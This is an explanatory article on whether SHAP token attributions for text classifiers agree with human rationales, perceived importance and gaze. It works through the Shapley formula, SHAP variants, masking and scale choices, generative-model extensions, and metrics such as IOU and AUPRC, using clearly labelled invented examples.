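# Do SHAP Token Attributions Match What Human Readers Find Salient?

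## Three ways to ask what readers find salient

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), published by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee in 2017, is a method for explaining single predictions of machine-learning models. Developers often use it for text classification, in which a model reads a passage and gives it one label from a fixed list. For example, a model might label a hotel review positive or negative, or a social media post hateful, offensive or normal. SHAP gives each piece of the passage a number that estimates how far that piece moved the model towards or away from the label.

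Take the review "Lovely staff, tiny room." Suppose that a classifier labels it positive and that SHAP returns these scores (the review and the numbers are invented):

| Lovely | staff | , | tiny | room | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.41 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.17 | −0.03 | +0.14 |

Whether this row matches what people find salient in the review depends on what researchers ask them to do. Researchers can show people the review without the scores and ask them to mark the words that justify "positive". They can also colour the words by their scores and ask how important each word was to the model. A third option is to record where people look with an eye tracker. The same person could, without contradicting herself, mark "Lovely", rate the full stop as unimportant although it is visibly coloured, and look longest at "staff".

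High SHAP scores fall partly on the words people would mark and partly elsewhere. When people see the scores as colours, their ratings mostly follow the colours, but word length, neighbouring words and their own opinions can skew those ratings. Neither finding shows whether the scores describe the model correctly.

### Tokens, scores and heat maps

The units in the table are tokens, the pieces a language model splits its input into. A token can be a whole word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark, so the comma and the full stop have their own scores.

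An explanation method gives each token in a text an attribution score, a number that measures the token's influence on one prediction. SHAP is one of several such methods, and its scores are based on game theory. *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, a tutorial for the related software library shapiq, treats each token as a "player" whose score is its contribution to the predicted sentiment. The same word can receive different scores in different predictions. For example, "tiny" counts against a hotel room here but could count in favour of a phone charger.

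A heat map shows the scores as colours over the text. In the text plot described in SHAP's documentation, red marks tokens that raise the model's output and blue marks tokens that lower it. "Lovely" would be deep red, the full stop a paler red, and "tiny" blue. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, instead used shades of a single colour, with stronger shades for more important words. This kind of display shows how strong a score is but not its direction.

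### Marking the words that justify a label

A human rationale is the set of words that a person marks as evidence for a label, without seeing any scores. The idea dates from 2007, when Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko had annotators highlight the text that supported their own labels.

*Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) describes a data collection very similar to the invented example. Five students annotated beer and hotel reviews, 200 for each of six tasks such as judging a hotel's cleanliness or service. They had to highlight short, coherent pieces of text that were sufficient to support the label, and they could flip the label if they thought it was wrong. A student would probably highlight "Lovely staff", since "Lovely" alone is hardly a coherent phrase, so "staff" would count as salient despite its small score. If told to mark only words with positive force, the same student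 would highlight only "Lovely".

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) words the task differently. Crowdworkers labelled about 20,000 social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. Where the majority chose hateful or offensive, workers then highlighted the words or phrases that could be a reason for the label. They highlighted about five and a half tokens per post, in a dataset where the average post has about 23. Two or three people highlighted each post, and they were not always the people who had labelled it. The researchers left 919 posts out of their analysis because the three annotators had each picked a different label.

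So "the words people mark" is a somewhat loose target. It depends on the instruction, the choice of annotators, and what each annotator thinks marking is for. Schuff and colleagues point out that highlighted text can be a summary complete enough to support the whole decision, or a few influential pieces of evidence with the rest left out. An annotator who treats the task as summarizing might well mark "tiny room" too, as part of what the reviewer weighed, while SHAP gives both words negative scores for the label "positive".

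### Rating words in a coloured display

Perceived importance is a reader's rating of how much a word mattered to the model, given after seeing the scores. Schuff and colleagues showed crowdworkers coloured review sentences, including "Great Service, Thanks Don.", and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important they thought the word "Don" was to the model. The colour was the participants' only direct evidence about the model, and they were not asked whether a name should matter to the sentiment of a review.

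The main experiment used no real model. The researchers coloured the words at random because a real model's reasoning may make no sense to people, and a display has to convey senseless scores as reliably as sensible ones. A strongly coloured full stop is a useful test case because a reader who assumes that the model reads as she does may discount it, even though the display marks it as highly influential.

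Word length and sentiment affected the ratings, in addition to the colour. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) found that word length also affected them when the colours showed actual SHAP values. Schuff and colleagues suspect that sentiment had an effect because participants partly answered an easier question than the one they were asked, which was which words they would have relied on themselves. If so, the two tasks overlap in practice, because a participant who is asked to read a colour is partly producing a rationale.

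### Recording where people look

Eye tracking is attractive because it records something people already do as they read, whereas marking words is slow and deliberate. Annotation guidelines and the annotators' demographics can also bias which words get marked, as Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*. *WebQAmGaze* (2023), which presents a dataset of eye movements that Ribeiro and colleagues recorded through ordinary webcams, argues that gaze could replace the conscious marking of words.

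But people look at words for many reasons. In the same dataset, longer words took longer to read, a well-known effect in reading research. Word length is therefore related to both gaze and the ratings of coloured words, probably for different reasons. Schuff and colleagues hypothesise that length affects the ratings because longer words have a larger coloured area in a heat map.

The best evidence on sentiment comes from *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022). The study used recordings of 12 native English speakers reading sentences from movie reviews for their sentiment, and tested which model best predicted the time they spent on each word. The two best predictors were the E-Z Reader, a model of eye movements that has no information about the reader's task, and word frequency in a large collection of British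 English, which helps because people look longer at rare words. Both did better than the attention patterns of large language models such as BERT. The success of word frequency suggests that looking time does not closely follow the evidence for a label.

The same researchers then fed a sentiment classifier the words of each sentence one at a time, in order of looking time, and measured how quickly it reached the right label. Human gaze worked about as well as the E-Z Reader for ordering the words, and less well than small neural networks trained for the task. Gaze tended to put nouns first, whereas one of those networks gave more weight to adjectives. In "Lovely staff, tiny room.", gaze would put "staff" or "room" ahead of "Lovely", although "Lovely" is a better clue to whether the guest was happy. Gaze did better on relation extraction, where readers search a sentence for a stated relation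 between, say, a person and a place. On that task, only the small networks gave a more effective order.

The webcam study by Brandl and colleagues compared where people looked with what annotators marked in the same texts. Participants read with a question on the screen, and the researchers checked whether the longest looks fell on the words that annotators had marked as the answer. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect recovery, gaze averaged about 60% for English and Spanish and about 70% for German, though the German group had only 19 participants. These scores are better than chance but far too low for gaze to replace marking. Gaze did rank explanation methods much as the annotators' rationales did, so it may still serve for coarse comparisons. Eye movements also show the search for an answer more clearly than they show a reader judging the tone of a review, so these figures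 may overstate how well gaze would work for sentiment.

*Disentangling Subjectivity and Uncertainty for Hate Speech Annotation and Modeling using Gaze* (Alacam et al., 2025) found that gaze patterns also give useful indications of annotators' uncertainty and subjective evaluation. A long look at a word may mean that the word decided the reader's judgment, or that the reader was unsure about it. Comparing SHAP with gaze can therefore show whether high scores fall on words that readers look at for a long time, but not whether readers would give those words as their reasons.

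### Convincing people and describing the model

What any of these experiments can prove about SHAP depends on the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out this distinction, drawing on earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its prediction. Researchers commonly measure plausibility as agreement with human rationales, assuming that people will find an explanation convincing if it picks the words they would have picked.

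A heat map with "Lovely" in deep red is plausible. But suppose the classifier has learned a quirk of its training data, in which satisfied guests end their sentences with a full stop and angry ones don't. Then the score of +0.14 on the full stop may be faithful, even though it will look absurd. Most readers would much prefer the look of a method that skipped punctuation and coloured only adjectives, although it would describe this model less accurately.

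Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that is convincing but wrong about the model. They include the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP among works that do not clearly separate the two properties. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation fitted the model would not need the explanation.

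Testing whether people make better decisions with an explanation also doesn't show whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the odd ones, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights are by design unrelated to how the model reached its output.

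This limits what one can conclude from ratings of a coloured display. If people consistently rate long words above short ones of the same colour, they have misread the display, and a designer might try a different one, such as a bar chart. But the ratings are not evidence that SHAP chose the wrong words. Schuff and colleagues say that people can misunderstand scores that are entirely faithful. A reader may also interpret every shade correctly in a heat map that misrepresents the model.

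Rationales have the opposite limitation, because they can show that SHAP and people choose different words but not which choice describes the model. Mathew and colleagues used LIME, another attribution method, to list the words that mattered to six classifiers when labeling one hateful post. Several classifiers chose the correct label, but their important words differed. The standard BERT model relied on several of the words that annotators had marked and still chose the wrong label. This one example shows that a model can rely on some of the same words as people without reaching the same decision. If a researcher had adjusted the method until its scores matched the annotators' marks for all six classifiers, the scores would have hidden the differences between them.

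So if an annotator marks only "Lovely" and SHAP adds the full stop, asking more annotators will not resolve the disagreement. SHAP's score is a claim about the classifier and can be tested on the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the usual test, which is to erase the tokens that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the model's decision changes. Here one would delete the full stop, rerun the classifier, and see whether "positive" became less likely.

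## How SHAP gives each token a score

To compute a token's SHAP value, the software hides some of the other tokens, runs the model with and without that token, and records the difference in output. It repeats this many times, hiding different tokens, and averages the differences. The averaging rule comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among its members when some of them help or hinder each other. SHAP treats the tokens as the members and the model's output as the earnings.

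### The Shapley formula

In slightly simpler notation than Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use, the score of token $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

- $\phi_i$ is the SHAP value of token $i$.
- $N$ is the set of all tokens in the text, and $n$ is the number of tokens in it.
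- $S$ is a subset of the tokens that leaves out $i$, and $|S|$ is its size. The sum runs over every such subset, including the empty one.
- $v(S)$ is the model's output, for example the probability of "positive", when the model sees only the tokens in $S$ and the software masks the rest.
- The square bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$, meaning the change in the output when $i$ joins the tokens in $S$.
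- The fraction is a weight. The exclamation mark stands for a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. If someone uncovered the tokens one at a time in random order, the fraction would be the chance that exactly the tokens in $S$ came before $i$.

So the score is the average change that a token makes at the moment it appears, over all possible orders of appearance. In any one order, each step starts where the last one ended, and the changes therefore add up to the full distance from the first output to the last. Their averages must add up to the same distance:

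$$\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$$

Here $v(N)$ is the prediction for the whole text and $v(\varnothing)$ is the baseline, the output when every token is masked. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and game theorists call it efficiency. The invented scores for "Lovely staff, tiny room." add up to +0.42, so with a baseline of 0.50, the predicted probability of "positive" is 0.92.

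Many other ways of splitting 0.42 among six tokens would also pass this check, so Lundberg and Lee add two more requirements. Missingness means that an absent feature gets no credit. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a token contributes at least as much as before, whichever other tokens are present, its score must not fall. They prove that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one score per feature, only the Shapley formula meets all three requirements. But the proof takes the way of hiding features as given. Hiding words differently gives different scores, which are also the only ones that meet the requirements for that way of hiding.

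### Two worked examples

Suppose a classifier reads the two-word review "not bad". It gives "positive" a probability of 0.5 with both words masked, 0.3 with only "not" visible, 0.1 with only "bad" visible, and 0.7 with both visible (all invented numbers). The words can be unmasked in two orders, so SHAP gives each order a weight of one half.

| Order of appearance | Change from "not" | Change from "bad" |
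|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 |
| "bad", then "not" | 0.7 − 0.1 = +0.6 | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 |
| Average | +0.2 | 0 |

The scores add up to 0.2, which is 0.7 minus 0.5, as they should. But "bad" scores zero, so a heat map would leave it uncoloured. A reader who had to justify "positive" would surely mark the whole phrase, since neither word is praise without the other. The classifier did respond to "bad", which moved the output by 0.4 in both orders, but in opposite directions, so the two changes average to zero.

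The second example has two words of praise with the same effect, say "superb" and "brilliant". The baseline probability is 0.5, and adding either word or both raises it to 0.9. Whichever word comes first adds 0.4 and the other adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each word gets (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.2, half of what it would get alone. A third synonym would lower each score to about 0.13. A person marking evidence has no reason to mark a word less firmly because the reviewer repeated the point, so a review full of praise can have many marked words but only pale SHAP colours.

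A simpler method, "leave-one-out", deletes each word in turn and measures how much the prediction changes. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examine it as an alternative that needs less computation and show that its scores need not add up to the prediction minus the baseline. In the second example, both words would get 0, because deleting only one of them leaves the prediction unchanged. In the first, "not" would get 0.6 and "bad" 0.4, which add up to five times the actual difference of 0.2. However, both words of "not bad" get a clearly positive score, which is closer to what the reader would mark.

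Lundberg and Lee tested whether people find the Shapley way of sharing credit natural. They gave online workers the complete rules of two tiny models and asked them to divide each model's output among its inputs. One model gave a sickness score of 5 to a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 to a patient with both, and 0 to a patient with neither. For a patient with both, the Shapley formula gives each symptom 1. In the other model, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and the group earned $1 for each question the best man got right. The formula divides the $5 into $3, $2 and $0. They found that the most common answers, among 30 people for the first task and 52 for the second, agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or with DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks.

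This is decent evidence that when people know exactly how the model works and have a fixed sum to hand out, they share credit much as Shapley did. But someone who highlights a hotel review doesn't know the classifier's rules and can mark as much evidence as she likes.

### Sampling

The two-word reviews each needed four runs of the model, one for every subset of the words. Each further token doubles that number. A text of 20 tokens has 1,048,576 subsets, and an average *HateXplain* post, with about 23 tokens, has more than eight million, which is too many to run through a language model in practice. SHAP's *Exact explainer* notebook confirms that the number of runs needed for exact Shapley values grows exponentially.

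Instead of trying every order, the software can draw some at random, uncover the tokens in each, and average the resulting changes in the model's output. A thousand orders of a 20-token text take at most about 20,000 runs of the model. The scores then depend partly on which orders are drawn. With a single sampled order, "not" in "not bad" would get either −0.2 or +0.6, while its exact score is +0.2. More orders bring the average closer to the exact value, but two runs of the software on the same text can still rank tokens with similar scores differently.

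Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses the sampled runs more economically. It fits a linear regression in which the inputs record which tokens were visible and the outcome is the model's output. The coefficients are the SHAP values, provided that each subset has the right weight:

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The term $\binom{n}{|S|}$ counts the subsets of size $|S|$. For 20 tokens, a subset with one visible token gets a weight of 0.05, while a subset with ten gets about one millionth. Runs with nearly all tokens hidden or nearly all visible are therefore the most informative about individual tokens. In tests on two decision trees, Lundberg and Lee got more accurate estimates from Kernel SHAP than from sampling orders with the same number of runs. Kernel SHAP still takes a lot of computation for large inputs. They used 50,000 samples to explain predictions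 for small images of handwritten digits.

### Partition SHAP and its tree

For text, the SHAP library uses Partition SHAP by default, which reduces the number of model runs by testing groups of tokens together. Partition SHAP is also the default version of SHAP in ferret, a software library for comparing explanation methods. The "SHAP" scores reported in a study of text classifiers may well be Partition SHAP scores, which are not quite the Shapley values given by the formula above.

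The method first arranges the tokens in a tree. At the top is the whole text, which splits into two parts, each of which splits again, down to single tokens. Take the four tokens "clean", "room", "not" and "bad", and let the tree split them into "clean room" and "not bad". Partition SHAP then works downwards:

1. It treats the two pairs as if they were two words and divides the credit between them as in the "not bad" example. This takes four runs: everything hidden, each pair alone, and everything visible.
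2. It splits "not bad" into its two words and divides the credit again, once with "clean room" hidden and once with "clean room" visible, and averages the two results.
3. It does the same for "clean room".

The method needs fewer runs because it skips some combinations of tokens. For example, it never tests "not" with "clean" visible and "room" hidden, because the tree keeps "clean" and "room" together. According to SHAP's own description, the computation with a balanced tree grows with the square of the number of tokens instead of exponentially. For such a tree over 16 tokens, the full calculation takes 172 runs, compared with 65,536 for the Shapley formula.

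The documentation calls the resulting scores Owen values, after a variant of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. A contributor to the project argues on GitHub that they should be called Winter values, because the tree has groups inside groups and the Winter value is the extension to that case. *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Fulop, 2024) also uses "Winter value" for nested groups. One of SHAP's own notebooks, *Simple California Demo 2.0*, labels the method's output "binary Winter values", though the calculation is the same under either name.

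The tree affects the scores as well as the amount of computation. With three of the interchangeable words of praise from the earlier example, the Shapley formula gives each about 0.13. If the tree pairs the first two, however, the pair and the third word each get 0.2. The pair's score is split evenly, so the first two words get 0.1 each, half the score of the third, even though all three do the same thing. According to SHAP's documentation, the Shapley and tree-based values are identical for a model that simply adds up the effects of its inputs. Language models don't work this way, because the effect of one word can depend on another, as in "not bad".

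Often the software doesn't reach the bottom of the tree. SHAP's *text plot* notebook explains that users often want to run the model fewer times than the text has tokens, so the software leaves some stretches unsplit and treats each as a single unit. In one film review in the notebook, the seven tokens of "Many of the jokes fall flat." form a unit with a score of −0.775. When the library summarizes scores over many texts, it divides a unit's score equally among its tokens, so "flat" and "of" each get −0.11. Another review contains an unsplit passage of 82 tokens.

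Equal shares can bring the scores closer to what a reader would mark. If the software stopped before splitting "not bad", the pair would keep its +0.2 and each word would get 0.1, so "bad" would no longer be blank. An older copy of SHAP's *Partition explainer* notebook similarly says that leaving credit on groups makes sense for contiguous pieces of text. But the groups don't always match the phrases a person would see. In SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, a notebook that explains film reviews, one group ends with "the great Van" and the next begins with "Damme kick style". The grouping also splits the name of the TV series "Babylon 5". A researcher who compares such scores with human rationales is therefore partly comparing the rationales with the software's grouping.

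### What stands in for a hidden word

A classifier can't process a sentence with a gap in it, so something has to replace each hidden token. Lundberg and Lee define the model's output for a partly hidden input as an average over the values the missing features could have had, given the visible ones. For "Lovely ___, tiny room." that would mean filling the gap with "staff", "view", "breakfast" and so on, then averaging the classifier's outputs, with each word weighted by how likely it is to occur there.

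The SHAP library uses a much cruder method in which, according to its documentation, the text masker returns only a single masked version, with no averaging. By default, it replaces each hidden token with the mask token that models like BERT were trained with, or with an ellipsis if the model has no such token. It can also replace several neighbouring hidden tokens with one placeholder. Captum, another attribution library, by default replaces missing text with an empty string, which amounts to deleting it.

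The choice of what replaces hidden words can greatly change their measured effect. In the film review notebook, the sentence "I like this movie." gets a score of 5.16 for "positive", measured in log-odds, a scale on which 0 means a probability of one half. Replacing "like this" with two mask tokens lowers the score by 4.56, to 0.60, while replacing it with one ellipsis lowers the score by only 0.94, to 4.22. In terms of probability, the mask tokens lower the prediction from 0.99 to 0.65, and the ellipsis leaves it at about 0.99. "Like this" therefore looks like the main reason for the prediction when mask tokens are used, but someone who saw only the ellipsis result might conclude that the words hardly matter.

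This is one comparison on one short sentence, and a full SHAP calculation would average over many such differences. It still shows that the score for "like" is always relative to whatever replaced it. The baseline also depends on the replacement. In the same notebook, the same classifier gives a baseline probability of "positive" of 0.437 for one review and 0.461 for another. Masked text may also be so unlike ordinary writing that it misleads the model, which is a separate question for tests of faithfulness.

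### Probability or log-odds

The next choice is which output to explain. Many classifiers report a probability $p$, and the software can explain either $p$ or its log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. Both scales always rank whole predictions in the same order, but equal changes in probability can be unequal in log-odds. For example, rises from 0.50 to 0.58 and from 0.90 to 0.98 are both 0.08 in probability, but in log-odds the first is 0.32 and the second about 1.69.

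Switching from probabilities to log-odds can change the colour of a word. The four outputs for "not bad" were 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.7, which become 0, −0.85, −2.20 and +0.85 in log-odds. The same calculation now gives "not" a score of +1.10 and "bad" a score of −0.25. "Bad" was exactly neutral on the probability scale but counts against "positive" here, although the classifier is the same.

In the film review notebook, one review begins by calling the film worth renting and later says that it is entertaining "but there is nothing that really blows you away". The classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.98.

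| Token | Score on probabilities | Score on log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Worth | +0.164 | +1.247 |
| entertaining | +0.085 | +0.964 |
| but | −0.114 | −1.739 |
| nothing | −0.111 | −1.313 |

By strength of score alone, "Worth" is the most important token in the left column and "but" is the most important in the right. An annotator who had marked "Worth" would therefore agree with SHAP's top token only in the left column. Part of the difference may come from the tree, since the software also grouped some tokens differently in the two runs.

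SHAP's formula guarantees that the scores sum correctly to the output on any scale. In SHAP's notebook, the probability-scale scores for this review add up, within rounding, to the distance from 0.461 to 0.982. The notebook is therefore a bit misleading when it recommends log-odds because probabilities "are not additive" and says that the conversion makes the scores sum correctly. The better reason to use log-odds is that many models add up evidence internally before they convert the total into a probability. Log-odds are closer to that total, so fewer effects look like interactions between words. However, readers probably find "this word raised the probability by 16 points" easier to understand.

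### From token scores to coloured words

SHAP scores tokens, but people mark words, so a researcher has to convert one into the other to compare them. In the film review notebook, the phrase "good sci-fi" includes the separate tokens "sci", "-" and "fi", which score 0.059, 0.014 and 0.039 on the probability scale. Adding these scores gives 0.112 for "sci-fi", averaging them gives 0.037, and taking the largest gives 0.059. The sum makes "sci-fi" the second most important word in the review, after "good", while the average puts it below "but", which scores 0.055.

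Adding the token scores is the only one of these options that preserves the total, so the word scores still sum to the prediction minus the baseline. It also favours words split into many tokens, which are mostly rare or long. Averaging avoids this bias but dilutes a strong token score with weak ones. The SHAP formula defines scores only for tokens, so it doesn't determine which option to use.

The ranking of tokens also depends on whether the scores keep their signs. In "Lovely staff, tiny room.", "Lovely" (+0.41) and the full stop (+0.14) have the two highest scores, but ranking by absolute value puts "tiny" (−0.17) second instead of the full stop. A display in shades of one colour, like the one Schuff and colleagues used, has to convert signed scores in some such way. Which ranking is fairer to SHAP depends on whether the annotators marked only reasons for "positive" or everything they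 weighed.

Finally, SHAP's plotting function colours the tokens, scaling the colours to the largest absolute score in the text. "Lovely" would therefore have the strongest possible red, and the full stop about a third of that. If all the scores were twenty times smaller, the colours would be the same, so a reader couldn't tell from them that no word mattered much. When the function draws several texts at once, it uses one colour range for all of them, so a text with such small scores would look almost blank beside the original. Participants could thus get quite different impressions of the same scores depending on whether they see reviews one by one or side by side.

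### Models that write their answers

The model discussed so far returns a probability for each label, but a generative model such as GPT returns text, and SHAP's formula requires a number. To get one, the SHAP library keeps the model's original answer fixed and measures how likely each token of that answer is when parts of the input are hidden, a technique its documentation calls teacher forcing. The resulting number is again a log-odds score.

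SHAP produces a separate explanation for each token of the answer. In SHAP's example, a model translates an English sentence of 21 tokens into 20 Spanish tokens, which gives 420 scores. Users can hover over a Spanish word to see which English words raised its score. Classification is simpler because the answer may be a single word, such as "positive", and its log-odds can then be used in place of the class probability.

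For a longer answer, the aim is to find which parts of the prompt were responsible for the answer as a whole. *TokenSHAP* (Goldshmidt and Horovicz, 2024) estimates Shapley values for the tokens of a prompt by random sampling. Naudot and colleagues, who use the same similarity measure as *TokenSHAP*, describe the steps. They give the model the full prompt and keep its answer. They then give it shortened prompts, convert each new answer into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and calculate its cosine similarity to the embedding of the original answer. This similarity takes the place of $v(S)$. If removing a part of the prompt makes the answer much less similar to the original, that part gets a high score.

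Such a score measures how much a token helps to keep the answer the same, rather than how much it counts for or against a label. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether "Lovely staff, tiny room." is positive or negative, and scores every token in the prompt. The words of the question may well get a large share of the credit, because without them the model might write something else entirely. An annotator marking evidence in the review would not mark the question. Naudot and colleagues avoid this mismatch in their own experiment by explaining only part of the prompt. They ask GPT-4.1 mini which disease a patient probably has, and hide only the symptoms.

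*TokenSHAP* reports better alignment with human judgments than existing methods. That claim is about prompts and whole answers, so it doesn't apply directly to a two-label sentiment classifier.

### When the output is random

Generative models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. This is awkward for the Shapley formula, which uses each $v(S)$ more than once and assumes its value stays the same. In "not bad", the output for "not" alone appears in the score of "not" as 0.3 − 0.5 and in the score of "bad" as 0.7 − 0.3. The two values of 0.3 cancel when the scores are added. If a random model returns 0.3 the first time and 0.4 the second, "not" still gets +0.2, but "bad" gets −0.05, and the total is 0.15 instead of 0.2.

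Naudot and colleagues prove the general version of this. If the software queries the model again each time the formula calls for an output, the scores are not guaranteed to sum to the prediction minus the baseline. Two other Shapley properties still hold, but the researchers point out that they depend on the answers the software happened to draw. Tokens get equal scores if their contributions are equal in those answers, and a token gets zero if it changes nothing in them. With random answers, even an irrelevant token will usually appear to change something, so it will get a small score.

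Naudot and colleagues propose saving the model's answer for each subset and reusing it. This restores all three properties and reduces the full calculation for ten symptoms from 10,240 model calls to 1,024. The model is still just as random, though, so the scores describe only one set of answers, and another set might have produced different scores. They warn that users may think the model is more predictable than it is. Averaging several answers for each subset makes the scores more stable, but if the software draws fresh answers each time it uses a subset, the scores may still not add up to the correct total.

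For longer prompts they also tried a sliding window, which calculates Shapley values for a few neighbouring features at a time and leaves everything outside the window visible. With windows of three, ten symptoms need only 64 calls. The scores are then no longer guaranteed to add up to the required total, and equal contributions may get unequal scores because two features can sit in different windows. In the experiment, saved answers gave the most stable agreement with the full calculation, leave-one-out fluctuated most, and the window was in between. However, the full calculation drew fresh answers each time, and the resulting noise probably caused some of the disagreement.

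*TokenSHAP* scores can vary between runs for two reasons, because the method samples both the subsets and the answers. Naudot and colleagues criticise it for being unstable and for not analysing what happens to the Shapley properties. If a *TokenSHAP* score and an annotator disagreed about a word, a researcher would first have to repeat the calculation to check whether the score stays the same.

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) deals with randomness by giving up Shapley values. The method replaces a token with another of similar meaning, collects many answers to both versions of the prompt, and tests whether the two sets of answers differ by more than answers to a single prompt differ among themselves. In one example, a request for legal advice, the model was sensitive to the person's name. The method can tell a real effect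 from chance, but it measures the effect of swapping in a similar word. A word could therefore be essential to the answer and still get a low score because its synonym would have worked just as well.

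## How agreement with human-marked words is measured

SHAP gives every token a numerical score, while a person either marks a word or doesn't, and different people rarely mark exactly the same words. Researchers therefore have to choose how to combine several people's marks into one reference and which metric to use to compare it with the SHAP scores. Either choice can change the measured agreement, even if the scores stay the same.

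### Two datasets with marked words

Three annotators labeled each post in *HateXplain*, but they marked words only in hateful and offensive posts, so the dataset can't be used to test whether SHAP picks the words people would mark in normal posts.

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added rationales to an existing dataset for natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, a man who leans over a pickup truck must be touching a truck, so the label is entailment. Annotators saw the correct label, highlighted the words they considered essential to it, and then wrote an explanation that reused at least half of those words. Three people annotated each pair in the validation and test sets, but only one did in the much larger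 training set. On average, people highlighted about four of the 21 tokens in a pair.

Camburu and colleagues encouraged annotators to focus on less obvious evidence rather than words that both sentences share. For neutral pairs, annotators could only highlight words in the hypothesis. If SHAP gives a high score to a premise word in such a pair, the word counts as a mistake no matter how much the classifier relied on it.

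*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought together seven datasets with human rationales, including e-SNLI, and defined metrics for them. It describes the e-SNLI rationales as more or less complete, meaning they contain all the evidence for the label. This description may be too generous, since Camburu and colleagues accepted explanations of neutral and contradictory pairs that gave only one reason. If SHAP picks out a second, equally good reason, the metrics count it as an error.

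### Combining several people's marks

Suppose a hotel guest writes "Friendly staff but our room smelled of smoke all week" and a classifier labels the sentence negative. The SHAP scores below are for the label "negative", and the bottom row shows how many of three annotators marked each word. The scores and annotations are invented.

| | Friendly | staff | but | our | room | smelled | of | smoke | all | week |
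|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | −0.25 | −0.04 | +0.10 | +0.02 | +0.08 | +0.22 | +0.03 | +0.30 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Marks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

One annotator marked "smelled" and "smoke", another marked those two words and "room", and the third marked the whole phrase "room smelled of smoke". A majority reference keeps the words at least two annotators marked: "room", "smelled" and "smoke". A union reference keeps every word anyone marked, so it also includes "of". A graded reference gives each word the share of annotators who marked it, which is 1 for "smelled" and "smoke", 0.67 for "room", 0.33 for "of" and 0 for the rest.

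Taking a majority vote on each word removes careless marks, but it also removes any reason that only one annotator noticed. Taking the union of all annotators' marks keeps both. Grading each word by how many annotators marked it preserves the most information, although three annotators can produce only four different values.

Mathew and colleagues use graded marks to train some of their models. They average the annotators' marks and convert the averages into weights that add up to 1 with the softmax function. Plain softmax would give a word that everyone marked only 2.7 times the weight of a word that no one marked, so they add a temperature setting that concentrates the weight on the marked words.

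### Four metrics for the same scores

Token F1 and intersection-over-union (IOU) compare two sets of words, so the researcher first has to turn the SHAP scores into a set by taking the top-k, the k tokens with the highest scores. If $A$ is that set and $H$ is the set of words in the human reference, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap H|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap H|}{|H|}$$

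$$\text{token F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}, \qquad \text{IOU} = \frac{|A \cap H|}{|A \cup H|}$$

Precision is the share of SHAP-selected words that people also marked, and recall is the share of human-marked words that SHAP also selected. Token F1 is high only if both are high. Intersection over union (IOU) is the number of words in both sets divided by the number of words in at least one of them.

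The majority reference has three words, so it seems fair to take SHAP's top three, which are "smoke", "smelled" and "but". Two of them are in the reference, so precision, recall and token F1 are all 0.67, and IOU is 2/4, or 0.5.

DeYoung and colleagues count a text as a match only if its IOU is above 0.5. With one reference per text, the IOU F1 for a dataset is the share of texts that match. The hotel sentence has an IOU of exactly 0.5, so it contributes 0. *ferret* (2022) describes IOU without this threshold, which would give the sentence 0.5. For a single text, IOU and token F1 contain the same information because each can be calculated from the other, and IOU is above 0.5 exactly when token F1 is above 2/3. Applying the threshold discards some of that information.

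The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) doesn't need a fixed k, because precision and recall are recalculated after each token in the SHAP ranking. A common way to compute the area is to average the precision at each marked word. "Smoke", "smelled" and "room" rank first, second and fourth, with precisions of 1, 1 and 3/4, so the average is 0.92. By this measure, the SHAP scores match the annotators' choices almost perfectly, even though the same scores fail completely on IOU F1.

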